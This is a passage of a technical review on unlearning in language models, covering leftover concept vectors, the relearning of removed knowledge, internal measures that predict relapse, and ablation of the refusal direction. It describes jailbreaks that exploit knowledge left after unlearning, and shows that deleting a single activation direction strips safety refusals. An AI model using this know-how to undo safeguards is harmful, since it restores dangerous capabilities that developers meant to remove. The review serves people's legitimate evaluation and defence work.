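Researchers can also look for the stored knowledge in the weights. An MLP's output is a sum of fixed vectors from its weight matrix, each multiplied by an activation that depends on the input. Passing one of these vectors through the model's output layer gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. For some vectors, the highest-scoring tokens share an obvious subject. For example, one vector's highest-scoring tokens include "Harry", "Hog", "Vol" and "wand".

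Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, call these concept vectors and built a benchmark of 285 of them, ConceptVectors. They searched LLaMA 2 7B and OLMo 7B, which each have about 352,000 candidates, used GPT-4 to score the clearest ones, and then checked those by hand. To confirm that a vector mattered, they added random noise to it and kept it only if the model's answers about the concept changed substantially and its answers about other concepts did not.

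Unlearning by gradient ascent or preference-style training hardly changed these vectors. In LLaMA, the 200 highest-scoring tokens before and after unlearning had an overlap of at least 0.98, where 1 means identical sets, and the vectors still pointed in almost exactly the same direction. But the models' answers about the concepts changed greatly. MEMIT, an editing method that writes to several MLP layers, changed the vectors more and did less damage to answers about other concepts.

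Hong and colleagues then tested whether jailbreaks use the remaining vectors. For ten concepts, they measured how strongly questions about a concept activated its vector in LLaMA, with and without an adversarial string found by automated search. With the string, average activation rose from 1.42 to 2.92 in a model unlearned with a preference method, above the original model's 2.50 without an attack. In a model unlearned with Gradient Difference, it rose from 2.14 to 3.51.

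The attack raised the original model's activation by about the same amount, from 2.50 to 4.02. It therefore increases the use of the vector, which unlearning had left in place, and does not have to reverse anything specific to unlearning. Attacks in less common languages lowered the activations in all three models, so not every jailbreak works this way.

To test whether destroying a concept vector makes jailbreaks less successful, the researchers used Needle, which damages the vector. They scored how closely each answer matched the original model's, from 0 to 1. With settings that kept answers about other concepts at 0.7 to 0.8, LLaMA's answers about the removed concept scored no more than 0.05 under jailbreaks. Fine-tuning methods with similar side effects scored at least 0.4 higher.

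This is direct evidence that a trace in the weights contributes to vulnerability, but the test favors Needle. The benchmark includes only vectors already shown to disrupt answers about the concept when damaged, and the researchers chose ten that held an unusually large amount of concept-specific knowledge. Across the whole benchmark, answers about the removed concept still scored 0.53 in LLaMA, so other weights also store much of the knowledge. Destroying a concept vector therefore rules out only that vector as a source of the knowledge, though finding one unchanged is still a warning that the knowledge could return. The search also covered only MLPs, and attention heads may store facts too.

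Individual MLP vectors often mix several concepts. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik et al., 2025) introduces PISCES, which separates them with a sparse autoencoder before editing. It finds the features that promote tokens related to the target concept, gives those features negative values in the vectors that contain them, and reconstructs the vectors. On Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the edits were 28 to 38% more robust to relearning than those of earlier methods. Because the values are negative, an edited vector can suppress the concept instead of just omitting it, so greater robustness does not by itself prove erasure. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also found that success depends on whether the autoencoder has learned coherent features for the concept.

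### Retraining can rebuild the concept elsewhere

Even if an edit destroys every component that carries a concept, later training may create new ones. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, fine-tuned three small language models to label names of people, places and organizations. They ranked all the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, pruned the top half by setting their weights to zero, and retrained the models on the original task.

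In DistilBERT, pruning reduced the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.937 to 0.034. Training then restored it to 0.915 after two epochs (full passes through the training data) and 0.928 after eight. This recovery differs from self-repair, which happens without any change to the weights.

The concept also moved toward earlier layers. Before pruning, the last layer had the largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names, 22%. After retraining, layer 4 had the largest share, 20%, and the last layer had 9%. In DistilGPT2, the concept also moved from the last layer to the ones before it, while in GPT-2 it spread more evenly.

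Neurons that took over the concept tended to be ones that already represented something similar. One DistilBERT neuron originally responded most to words including "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs of retraining, it responded most to "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus", and later to "Bronze" again. Lo and colleagues caution that the link between old and new concepts is only a tendency.

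If the concept returned in other neurons, a monitor that watched only the pruned ones would miss it. Each round of training therefore requires a new search for the concept.

But the experiment doesn't show that pruning left hidden knowledge of place names. The retraining data contained labeled place names, and the original fine-tuning had taken only three epochs, so recovery in two epochs is not remarkably fast. The experiment also had no control model that had never learned the concept. The choice of neurons is open to doubt in DistilGPT2, where pruning the supposed concept neurons lowered F1 less (from 0.434 to 0.385) than pruning the same number of random neurons (from 0.443 to 0.219).

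### A network whose knowledge researchers can read

In a large model, nobody knows exactly how the weights encode a fact. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using two-layer networks small enough that the encoding can be read from the weights. Each network learns to detect whether any clause in a logical formula is true. An example of a clause is "variables 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". Training produces "positive" neurons, whose weights visibly encode the clauses, and "negative" neurons, which prevent false alarms. One clause serves as the concept to unlearn.

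The researchers compared three removal methods, tuned so that the network missed the target clause every time but still recognized the others:

- Gradient ascent trained the network to do worse on the target clause.
- The task vector method trained a copy of the network to do better on the target clause, then subtracted the resulting weight change from the original.
- Distillation trained a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the old one on data without the target clause.

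They then fine-tuned the networks for up to 60 epochs and recorded when each network again detected at least 80% of the target cases. The table gives median times. Its last column shows how much the weights that encoded the clause changed direction during removal, where 0 means no change and 1 means perpendicular to the original direction.

| Removal method | Fine-tuned on the target clause | Fine-tuned on all clauses | Fine-tuned only on other clauses | Change in encoding |
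|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 epochs | 9 epochs | 37 epochs, but 54% did not recover | 0.000 to 0.002 |
| Task vector | 10 epochs | 10 epochs | 14 epochs, but 17% did not recover | 0.004 to 0.017 |
| Distillation | 17 epochs | None recovered | None recovered | about 1.0 |

Gradient ascent and task vectors hid the clause, but the weights still encoded it almost perfectly, and many networks recovered it when trained on data that never contained it. Recovery was even more common when the clauses shared variables. In those networks, training on the other clauses restored the target clause in 83% of cases after gradient ascent and in all cases after the task vector method, compared with 6% after distillation.

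Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations for recovery from unrelated data: removal had moved the weights so little that any small disturbance might undo it, or training on the other clauses might push the weights back toward where they started. To test these, they measured how much of each weight change during fine-tuning lay along the line of the original removal. For the task vector method, the average share was at least 0.91 in every condition. Random changes would typically give about 0.35 to 0.5 for clauses of this size, so chance drift is a poor explanation. Learning the other clauses also restored the old encoding of the removed one.

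Distillation succeeded without locating the mechanism, because it never copied the old weights. Lee and colleagues found the same advantage in language models. But the distilled networks here also failed to learn the target clause when it was part of the full training data. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the networks' new encoding doesn't easily accommodate another clause. Some of the networks' resistance may therefore reflect difficulty in learning rather than absence of the old knowledge.

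### Which locations help

A location is useful for removal if every way of expressing the knowledge depends on it. Editing the lookup stage affects both sentences and multiple-choice answers, while editing the extraction stage blocks one way of expressing the fact and leaves others available. Output tracing tends to identify extraction components because it ranks components by their effect on one kind of answer. The edit also has to change the stored encoding, because in the small networks a slight shift in the weights can stop a clause from affecting the output while leaving almost all of its encoding in place.

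Evidence that localization itself makes removal last is still limited. In the relearning test on athletes, lookup edits clearly beat edits placed by causal tracing but had a much smaller advantage over edits to the whole model. A developer who locates a mechanism first should therefore compare the result with an edit of the whole model that causes similar side effects.

It is also hard to confirm that a localization method has found the right weights. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that scoring one method against weights chosen by another measures only whether the two agree. In the LACUNA testbed, researchers choose which weights will store the knowledge before they train the model on the data. They can then test whether an unlearning method changed those weights, though knowledge placed this way may be easier to isolate than facts a model learned in ordinary pretraining.

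## Which internal measurements predict that knowledge will return?

To test whether an internal measurement predicts relearning, researchers can take a set of unlearned models, measure each one's internals, retrain them all in the same way, and check whether the models with the worst scores regained the most knowledge. Very few have done this. Most comparisons test something easier, whether a measurement can distinguish a model trained on the forget set from one that never saw it. A measurement that fails this test is unlikely to predict relearning. Passing doesn't show that it can, because an unlearned model may differ from both kinds and hold the knowledge in a blocked or displaced form.

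Che and colleagues showed that tampering tests help predict the results of prompt attacks, but those tests require attacking every model. A measurement that needs no attack would take less work.

### Sixty models with known histories

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, built the test bed that later comparisons use or imitate. They trained 60 Llama models with 1 billion parameters on TOFU's fictitious authors. Thirty learned the facts about the 20 authors in the forget set from the original answers, paraphrases or biographies. The other thirty never saw those facts. Some trained only on the retain set, and others also trained on wrong answers to the same questions or on celebrity biographies. This variety keeps a measure from scoring well just by detecting a format.

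A measure's AUC (also called AUROC) is the share of pairs that the measure ranks correctly, where each pair has one model from each group. With 30 models in each group, there are 900 pairs.

Dorna and colleagues also examined about 400 unlearned models. They recorded how each measure changed when they rounded the weights to 4 bits and when they trained the models on the forget set for one epoch. All 12 measures in their ranking used the models' outputs. Lee and colleagues used the same design, with 150 unlearned models from eight methods, to compare their activation patching score with 19 other measures, including three based on the models' internals.

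### The Unlearning Depth Score

Lee and colleagues' Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) compares how far the log-probability of the correct answer drops when activations from two other models are patched into the full model, which was trained on the forget set. At layer *l*, the drop is Δᴿ(*l*) with activations from the retain model and Δᵁ(*l*) with activations from the unlearned model.

The tester first marks the words in each answer that carry the fact, such as "historical fiction" in a sentence about an author's genre, because any model can predict the stock wording around them. Every model reads the question and the correct answer up to the token it has to predict, and the drops are averages over the marked tokens. Layers where Δᴿ(*l*) is 0.05 or less don't count, because there the retain model's activations serve the full model about as well as its own. Each remaining layer has an erasure ratio,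 *E*(*l*) = Δᵁ(*l*) / Δᴿ(*l*), kept between 0 and 1, and the score for a question is their weighted average:

UDS = Σ Δᴿ(*l*) *E*(*l*) / Σ Δᴿ(*l*)

The model's score is the average over all questions. The full model always does the decoding, so an unlearning method can't get a high score just by damaging the last layers of the model it edits.

As a check, Lee and colleagues scored models trained without different parts of the forget set. In the 1-billion-parameter version, a model trained without 10% of it scored 0.153, and one trained without 50% scored 0.496. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the scores were 0.101 and 0.455. These intermediate scores track the share of missing knowledge reasonably well. The ends of the scale provide little evidence, since the full model scores about 0 and the retain model scores exactly 1 by construction.

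The table compares UDS with the other internal measures and two good output measures. CKA (centered kernel alignment) compares how two models' activations arrange the same texts relative to one another. Fisher information measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to small changes in each weight. Truth ratio compares the probabilities a model assigns to a right and a wrong answer. Extraction strength is 1 minus the share of an answer that a tester must supply before the model completes the rest correctly.

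| Measure | Uses | AUC | Stability under 4-bit rounding | Stability under relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | Activations | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 |
| Truth ratio | Outputs | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 |
| Logit lens | Activations | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 |
| Extraction strength | Outputs | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 |
| Fisher information | Gradients | 0.712 | 0.583 | 0.946 |
| CKA | Activations | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 |

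UDS ranked about 874 of the 900 pairs correctly, the truth ratio 852 and the logit lens 834. With only 60 models, gaps this small could be chance. All three did much better than the last two measures. CKA did poorly because two models can arrange texts differently and know the same facts. The truth ratio did better than CKA without any access to the model's internals, so such access doesn't by itself make a measure more accurate.

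### One answer, two verdicts

UDS and the logit lens can give very different results for the same answer. Lee and colleagues give an example from a model trained to prefer "I don't know" over the correct answer, "historical fiction". For the logit lens, they passed each model's activations through the full model's output layer, then calculated erasure ratios as they did for UDS. The table shows every second layer from layer 7 to the last, layer 15. "Retain" and "unlearned" are the drops in log-probability compared with the full model.

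| Layer | Patching: unlearned | Patching: retain | Ratio | Logit lens: unlearned | Logit lens: retain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.059 | 0.053 | 0.000 | 0.812 | 0.312 | 1.000 |
| 9 | 0.039 | 0.346 | 0.113 | 1.375 | 1.375 | 1.000 |
| 11 | 0.088 | 0.838 | 0.105 | 2.062 | 1.250 | 1.000 |
| 13 | 0.299 | 1.299 | 0.230 | 2.465 | 0.926 | 1.000 |
| 15 | 0.436 | 1.713 | 0.254 | 0.436 | 1.713 | 0.254 |
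| Whole score | | | 0.209 | | | 0.801 |

For patching, the five unlearned drops add up to 0.862, counting the negative one as zero, and the retain drops add up to 4.249. Their ratio is 0.20, close to the full score of 0.209. By this measure, about a fifth of the knowledge is gone, compared with four fifths by the logit lens.

At layer 11, the output layer recovers the answer less well from the unlearned model's activations than from those of the retain model, which never learned it. If the knowledge were simply absent, the drop should be similar in both models, so the larger drop suggests that unlearning has distorted the activations. When the full model's remaining layers process the same activations, the drop is only 0.088, apparently because those layers can correct the distortion and a fixed output layer can't. The two methods agree at layer 15 because only the output layer comes after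 it.

The logit lens would have been falsely reassuring here, but this is one answer, which Lee and colleagues chose to illustrate the problem. Across the 60 models, the logit lens was nearly as good as patching. But those models had learned or not learned the facts in ordinary training, so no unlearning method had distorted their activations. The AUC may therefore understate how much worse the logit lens does than patching on unlearned models, for which no comparable ground truth exists.

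### A stable score is not a forecast

The last column of the comparison looks like a test of prediction, but it measures something else. Suppose one epoch of training on the forget set changes a measure by *d*ᵁ in an unlearned model and by *d*ᴿ in the retain model. Lee and colleagues define stability as

*R* = 1 − |*d*ᵁ − *d*ᴿ| / (|*d*ᵁ| + |*d*ᴿ|)

If a metric changes by 0.10 in the retain model, *R* is 0.91 when the metric changes by 0.12 in the unlearned model and 0.20 when it changes by 0.90. ROUGE, which measures how many of the right answer's words appear in the model's reply, scored 0.20. Models that counted as unlearned under ROUGE recovered their answers much faster than the retain model learned them. UDS scored 0.90 because it changed by similar amounts in the retain and unlearned models.

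This stability doesn't show that UDS is a strong predictor of lasting erasure, though Lee and colleagues argue that it does and that developers could therefore skip relearning tests. They suggest that brief retraining restores the answers by realigning the output and hardly changes the deeper knowledge that UDS measures. If so, the answers can return while UDS stays the same. A measure that didn't respond to relearning at all would be perfectly stable, but it wouldn't predict whether the answers would return.

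Supporting the claim would require showing that models with a higher UDS regain fewer answers. The paper has scores for 150 models before and after relearning but doesn't report this correlation. It calculates stability only for models that kept at least 80% of their usefulness and that the measure itself classed as unlearned, which for UDS means a score of at least about 0.77. A developer would need to know whether those models gave the forgotten answers again.

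In a rough comparison across two papers, the unlearning method with the highest UDS of three also had the worst relapse. In a ranking of unlearning methods on the same 20 authors, the selected RMU model had a UDS of 0.667, compared with 0.619 for NPO and 0.515 for Gradient Difference. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, which uses the same forget set and model size, relearning raised extraction strength by 0.644 for RMU, 0.430 for Gradient Difference and 0.300 for NPO. The models in the two papers were trained with different settings, so this isn't a proper test of whether UDS predicts relapse, but the result is a good reason to run one.

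UDS scores also can't exceed 1, so a model with badly damaged activations gets the same score as one that never learned the facts. Developers without a retain model can still rank models by the average Δᵁ alone, which gave almost the same order as UDS (a rank correlation of 0.994), but that average doesn't show how close each model is to never having learned the facts. The evidence comes only from TOFU, which teaches its facts by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger warn that such facts are easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining.

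### How far the weights moved

*Distance Is Not Enough* compared its measures with relearning results. It started from a proposal by Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) that resistance to relearning is related to the distance ‖θᵁ − θ⁰‖ between the unlearned weights θᵁ and the original weights θ⁰.

A model's weights can change a lot without the model losing much knowledge. The researchers added random noise to every MLP weight of Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters. This moved the weights by 404 units, compared with 443 for a real unlearning method. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, so the model had forgotten almost nothing. After retraining on harmless text, its accuracy was slightly lower still. Anyone who looked only at the distance, or only at the lack of recovery, would have rated the noisy model as robust.

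Siddiqui and colleagues paired distance with a measure of linear mode connectivity in image models. The tester records the model's loss along a straight line from the original weights to the unlearned ones. If the loss rises and then falls along the way, a barrier separates the two, which might make it harder to get back to the original by retraining. In language models trained on TOFU, 42 of 46 checkpoints had no barrier, including some that relearned quickly and some that resisted relearning, so the measure can't rank them. The other four checkpoints all came from one pruning method.

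### Which weights moved

The paper's own measure, the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG), ignores the size of an edit and looks at where it falls. Each weight in a layer multiplies one input channel, meaning one number in the list that the layer receives. FRAG is calculated as follows:

1. Run the original model on small samples of the forget set and the retain set, and record how active each input channel is on each. Call these values *f* and *r*.
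2. Give each weight *W* a forget importance, |*W*| *f*/*r*, and a retain importance, |*W*| *r*/*f*.
3. Square the change that unlearning made to each weight.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity between the squared changes and the forget importances, and subtract the cosine similarity between the squared changes and the retain importances.

In an example with two weights of size 1, the first weight's channel has *f* = 4 and *r* = 1, and the second's has *f* = 1 and *r* = 4. The forget importances are 4 and 0.25, and the retain importances are 0.25 and 4. An edit that changes only the first weight has a cosine of 0.998 with the forget importances and 0.062 with the retain importances, so FRAG is 0.94. An edit that changes both weights equally has a cosine of 0.75 with each, so FRAG is 0, even though the edit moves the weights farther. Doubling either edit leaves its FRAG the same.

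This plausibly predicts relearning because, when a model trains on some text, the update to each weight is proportional to the activity of its input channel. If a channel is inactive on the retain set, training on that set can't change the channel's weights, so an edit there survives. The argument holds only for small updates, and it weakens when the attacker also has forget-set data, which activates those channels again.

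The main test therefore used the harder attack, one epoch of training on both sets. It covered 30 checkpoints of Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, produced with five unlearning methods and three sizes of forget set. The researchers left out models that unlearning had ruined. They calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the rise in extraction strength after the attack. A correlation of −1 would mean that a higher score always went with less recovery.

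FRAG's correlation was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance. One of the five methods was the paper's own, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), which deletes the kind of weights whose change improves the FRAG score. Without FRP's six checkpoints, the reported correlations were −0.74 for FRAG and −0.10 for distance. In the larger models, excluding FRP left distance with a correlation of +0.13, which has the wrong sign.

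The paper also lists the scores and recovery of each checkpoint. Recalculating from that list reproduces the correlations for distance exactly, but without FRP it gives only about −0.3 for FRAG, not the reported −0.74. Rounding in the listed scores is too small to explain the difference, though the reported correlation may come from another version of the score. This discrepancy makes the size of FRAG's advantage over distance uncertain.

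Either way, FRAG mainly separates dense methods, which change nearly all the weights a little, from the others. On a percentage scale, dense methods never scored above 0.016, while FRP's checkpoints scored from about 2 to 6 and those of an older pruning method from 0.2 to 1.6. The paper acknowledges that FRAG ranks dense methods only coarsely, but its results for two common ones, RMU and NPO, are worse than that suggests. RMU's FRAG was equal to or higher than NPO's in all six combinations of model and forget set, yet RMU recovered more every time. With 3 billion parameters and the smallest forget set, for example, RMU scored 0.016 and regained 0.646 in extraction strength, while NPO scored 0.004 and regained 0.068, so a developer choosing by FRAG would have picked the wrong method.

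The correlation also depends on the importance measure. On the 15 smaller models, replacing FRAG's importance term with Fisher information changed the reported correlation from −0.92 to +0.57. Two alternatives based on gradients and curvature gave correlations of −0.84 and −0.79, but they require more computation. FRAG itself takes about 25 seconds for a model with 1 billion parameters, while the shortest relearning attack takes about half an hour.

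A forecast also has to specify the attack, because a single score can't describe a model that resists some attacks but not others. One RMU model's extraction strength rose by 0.024 after training on the retain set, by 0.041 after training on the forget set, and by 0.776 after training on both together.

Even the edits with the highest FRAG left some of the knowledge in the model. In the smaller model with 20 authors to forget, FRP reduced extraction strength to 0.062, close to the retain model's 0.060. After ten epochs of training on both sets, it had risen to 0.752, compared with 0.365 for the retain model after the same training. FRP's edits resisted brief attacks better than the other methods, but the model still relearned faster than one that had never known the facts. This resistance also came with lower general usefulness, which was 0.408 compared with the retain model's 0.593.

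### Plain probes

Ordinary probes have done poorly in these comparisons. Dorna and colleagues planned to use probing as a third stress test, beside rounding and relearning. They took activations from layer 11 of 16 and passed them through the output layer of a model trained only on the retain set, which is closer to a logit lens than to a trained classifier. Performance was very poor on every measure and showed no clear trend, so they left probing out of the ranking. This is weak evidence about probes in general, since a single middle layer read through another model's output layer may have been a poor choice.

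In *Open-MMUnlearning*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, using a set of personal profiles with pictures. They trained linear probes to read the forgotten facts from layers 16 and 24, then converted the results into a forgetting score, where 1 means that the probe recovered nothing.

The model that had trained on the facts scored 0.993 and 0.996, compared with 0.984 and 0.993 for the model that had never seen them. By this test, both looked almost free of the knowledge, and the model that had it looked slightly more so. All ten unlearning methods scored between 0.946 and 0.999, including MMUnlearner (0.965 and 0.971). These scores can't count as evidence of removal, because a model that had nothing removed scores just as high.

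There may have been little knowledge for the probes to detect. The model trained on the facts correctly filled in 13.5% of the blanks in sentences about them, barely more than the 12.5% for the model without them. But it gave the right answers an average probability of 0.499, about twice the other model's 0.254, so the training had left some trace. Chen and colleagues excluded probing from their ranking of 13 measures. The measure that best separated models with the knowledge from models without it compared the distributions of their answer probabilities, and had an AUC of 0.991. The size of a model's gradients, the only measure in the ranking that requires access to the weights, had an AUC of 0.813.

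In the work of Orgad and colleagues, how easily a probe could extract gender helped predict which debiased classifiers would regain their bias. The probe was trained on many examples of a single attribute, and the activations stayed frozen during retraining. But a probe for a forgotten fact about one person has far fewer examples to train on, and relearning can change the activations themselves.

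### Directions that relearning restores

A different approach is to ask which parts of an edit retraining reverses. Xiao and colleagues, who found that unlearning mostly moves activations along a few dominant directions, measured this with a recovery ratio. If *h*⁰, *h*ᵁ and *h*ᴬ are the activations before unlearning, after it and after the relearning attack, the ratio along a direction *v* is

(*h*ᵁ − *h*ᴬ)·*v* / (*h*ᵁ − *h*⁰)·*v*

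Suppose a component starts at 10, unlearning lowers it to 2, and retraining brings it back to 9.2. Retraining has reversed 7.2 of the 8-point drop, so the ratio is 0.9. Ratios were often above 0.9 along the dominant directions and much lower along the minor ones.

This ratio can't forecast a relapse, because calculating it requires the activations after the attack. But a developer can measure what share of an edit lies along each direction before the attack happens. If the analysis by Xiao and colleagues is right, the developer could predict that an edit concentrated in the dominant directions will not last. Xiao and colleagues trained models to put more of the change into the minor directions and then ran relearning tests, but they did not use these shares to rank finished models.

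The results on cybersecurity questions suggest that this share would only partly predict whether knowledge returns. The table shows accuracy after retraining on other questions from the forget set. MLP Breaking unlearns by pushing each MLP's output away from its original direction. The gradient filter removes dominant components from the weight updates, and the minor-component loss removes them from the activations used in the unlearning loss.

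| Base method | Alone | With minor-component loss | With gradient filter | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 54.6% | 53.9% | 50.5% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 52.0% | 37.2% | 31.6% |

The original model scored 57.6%. Changing the loss alone hardly helped RMU, and it helped MLP Breaking by less than 4 points. Xiao and colleagues note that restricting the loss to minor directions doesn't restrict the weight update to them, which may be why the combination works better. A measure based on this idea would probably have to include both weights and activations, and nobody has yet tested one on models produced by many different methods.

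### A probe that scores below chance

An internal score can also look better than perfect. Rupa and Andy (2026) looked for a sign of memorization that different texts share in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*. They took passages that a model could recite, such as the opening of the MIT software license, and wrote a paraphrase of each that the model could not recite. They trained a linear probe to separate the memorized passages from the paraphrases on all but one pair, then tested it on the remaining pair. Because the probe wasn't trained on that passage, it couldn't succeed by recognizing the passage's words.

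Any two versions of a text may differ in ways unrelated to memorization. To control for this, Rupa and Andy ran the same test on two sets of unmemorized paraphrases and subtracted that accuracy from the original result. The remaining gap averaged 0.35 in Pythia-70M, 0.19 in GPT-2 Medium and 0.30 in Mistral-7B.

Behavioral unlearning left this signature in place. In a small model trained to recite one sentence, the probe was still 100% accurate after each of five published unlearning methods. Training the model to imitate one that had never memorized the sentence stopped the recitation, but the probe was still 92% accurate.

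Two of the paper's controls weaken this as evidence that the text could return. When Rupa and Andy deleted the probe's direction at one layer of Pythia-70M, the gap at that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model's ability to recite hardly changed, so the direction does not produce the recitation. Part of the signature also comes from the texts and the architecture, because a version of Pythia-70M with random weights, which had memorized nothing, still had an average gap of 0.188, compared with 0.323 in the trained model on the same passages.

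Their method, probe-geometry alignment, trains the model to remove the difference between memorized passages and paraphrases along the probe's direction at several layers, without constraining other directions. It made the passages harder for the model to recite, with less loss of general ability than the alternatives they tried. But it could reverse the difference instead of removing it, in which case a new probe labeled most memorized passages as paraphrases and most paraphrases as memorized. A probe that gets 46 of 48 test examples wrong has an accuracy of 4%, far below chance, but swapping its two labels raises that to 96%, so the model still represents the two kinds of text differently. An auditor who treats low accuracy as proof of removal would approve this model by mistake.

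Rupa and Andy recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy and 1 minus the accuracy. This correction changed the verdict for three of the ten edited models they audited with and without it, all three trained with their own method. It also raises the score that chance can produce. With randomly shuffled labels, the best corrected accuracy across five layers of Pythia-70M reached 0.929 in one run out of twenty, so even a corrected accuracy of 0.9 may be due to chance.

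The paper's main findings cover recitation, general ability and what new probes can detect. None comes from a relearning test, so they do not show whether a model with a weaker signature relearns the text more slowly.

### The measures side by side

In the table, "training history" means researchers tested whether the measure distinguishes between models that learned the facts and models that never did. Only the rows on weight distance and FRAG include a correlation with later recovery.

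| Measure | What it reads | Tested against | Result | Test bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning Depth Score | How well the full model answers from the unlearned model's activations | Training history | AUC 0.971 | 60 Llama 1B models, TOFU |
| Logit lens | Middle layers, through the full model's output layer | Training history | AUC 0.927 | Same |
| Fisher information | Sensitivity of predictions to each weight | Training history | AUC 0.712 | Same |
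| CKA | How the activations arrange texts | Training history | AUC 0.648 | Same |
| Weight distance | Size of the edit | Recovery after relearning | Correlation −0.36, or −0.10 without FRP | 30 unlearned Llama 1B and 3B models, TOFU |
| FRAG | Which weights the edit changed | Recovery after relearning | Correlation −0.78, or −0.74 without FRP (about −0.3 from the listed scores) | Same |
| Linear mode connectivity | Loss between the original and unlearned weights | Whether it can rank unlearned models | Zero for 42 of 46 models | Llama 1B, TOFU |
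| Layer 11 through a retain model's output layer | One middle layer | Other measures' scores | No clear trend | Llama 1B, TOFU |
| Linear probes | Layers 16 and 24 | Training history | Forgetting scores of 0.993 and 0.996 with the knowledge, 0.984 and 0.993 without | LLaVA-1.5-7B, personal profiles |
| Minor components | Directions in which the activations moved | Relearning, as a training method and not as a predictor | Little gain alone, more with a gradient filter | Llama-3.1-8B, WMDP and event years |
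| Memorization signature | A direction shared by memorized texts | Recitation | Deleting the direction hardly affected recitation | Pythia-70M |

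## Does ablating the refusal direction remove refusal everywhere?

Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests. Refusal is a useful test of internal evidence because researchers seemed to have traced it to a single direction in the activations, and deleting that direction made models stop refusing. A measurement along a deleted direction always gives zero, so only further tests of the models' outputs can show how much refusal is left.

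### The evidence for one direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a direction that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests. Deleting it made the model answer harmful requests it had refused before, so the direction was necessary for those refusals. Adding it made the model refuse harmless requests, so it was also sufficient to cause refusal.

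This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because changing the activations changed the behavior in 13 models.

Both tests can succeed even when the direction is only part of the cause. Suppose a model refuses whenever three internal signals add up to at least 7. On one set of harmful prompts the signals are 4, 4 and 2, so the model refuses. Deleting the first signal lowers the total from 10 to 6, and the model complies. Adding 7 to that signal on a harmless prompt makes the model refuse, so the signal passes both tests. But on other harmful prompts the signals are 4, 6 and 3, and deleting the first leaves 9, so the model still refuses. The first ablation showed that the signal was necessary for refusal on the prompts tested, but not whether the model could refuse without it on other prompts.

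Arditi and colleagues themselves found that their edited Llama 2 models refused far more often when the input included the default system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's request. They describe their result as an existence proof and do not claim to know what the direction represents.

Other changes to the input made less difference. Translation, for example, changes the wording of a harmful request but not the reason for refusing it. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* used translations of the same harmful and harmless prompts in 14 languages and found that the refusal direction carries over between languages.

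### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm, for example because a question is incomplete or asks for something they can't do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) estimated a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for two categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The similarity was 0.92 for hate speech and help with crimes, and close to zero for some other pairs. Sampling error can't explain the differences between categories, because directions estimated from separate samples of the same category had an average similarity of about 0.96 or more.

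The researchers then deleted one direction derived from safety refusals and tested Gemma on 47 requests per category that it had refused before. The table also shows how similar each category's own direction was to the direction for general harmful requests.

| Category | Similarity to the direction for general harmful requests | Requests Gemma still refused |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 0.23 | 45% |
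| Questions without a definite answer | 0.31 | 45% |
| Requests beyond the model's abilities | 0.30 | 45% |
| Incomplete requests | 0.13 | 34% |
| Harmful requests from a second dataset | 0.66 | 15% |
| General harmful requests | 1.00 | 11% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 0.51 | 6% |
| Requests from a test of excessive refusal | 0.63 | 4% |
| Help with crimes | 0.73 | 0% |
| Hate speech | 0.70 | 0% |
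| Inappropriate topics | 0.65 | 0% |

The ablation removed nearly all refusals in most of the safety categories but left a third or more in the four categories largely unrelated to safety. Those four also had the lowest similarities, all below 0.35, so similarity distinguished the categories where many refusals survived from those where few did. Eleven categories in one model are too few to establish similarity as a forecasting method.

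Whether the edit failed depends on what it was supposed to remove. A model that can't process audio should still say so after losing its safety training, and few people would consider that the same behavior as refusing to help with a crime. But after the same kind of edit, Llama-3-8B also still refused 43% of the harmful requests from the second dataset. Joad and colleagues had chosen these requests because Gemma refused them, so we can't tell from this figure how many refusals Llama lost.

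Adding any one of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful requests and at least 93% of harmless ones, but the reasons it gave depended on the direction. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all of the classified refusals cited the model's nature or limits. With the direction for general harmful requests, they all cited safety or ethics. If directions this different can all cause refusal, then showing that a direction causes refusal isn't enough to identify it as the one the model normally relies on.

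Sparse autoencoder features showed a similar overlap. For each category, the researchers listed the 1,000 features that best distinguished refused from answered requests. At each of three layers in Gemma, any two lists shared at least 731 features. Part of this overlap may come from the study's design, because most categories used the same harmless prompts for comparison.

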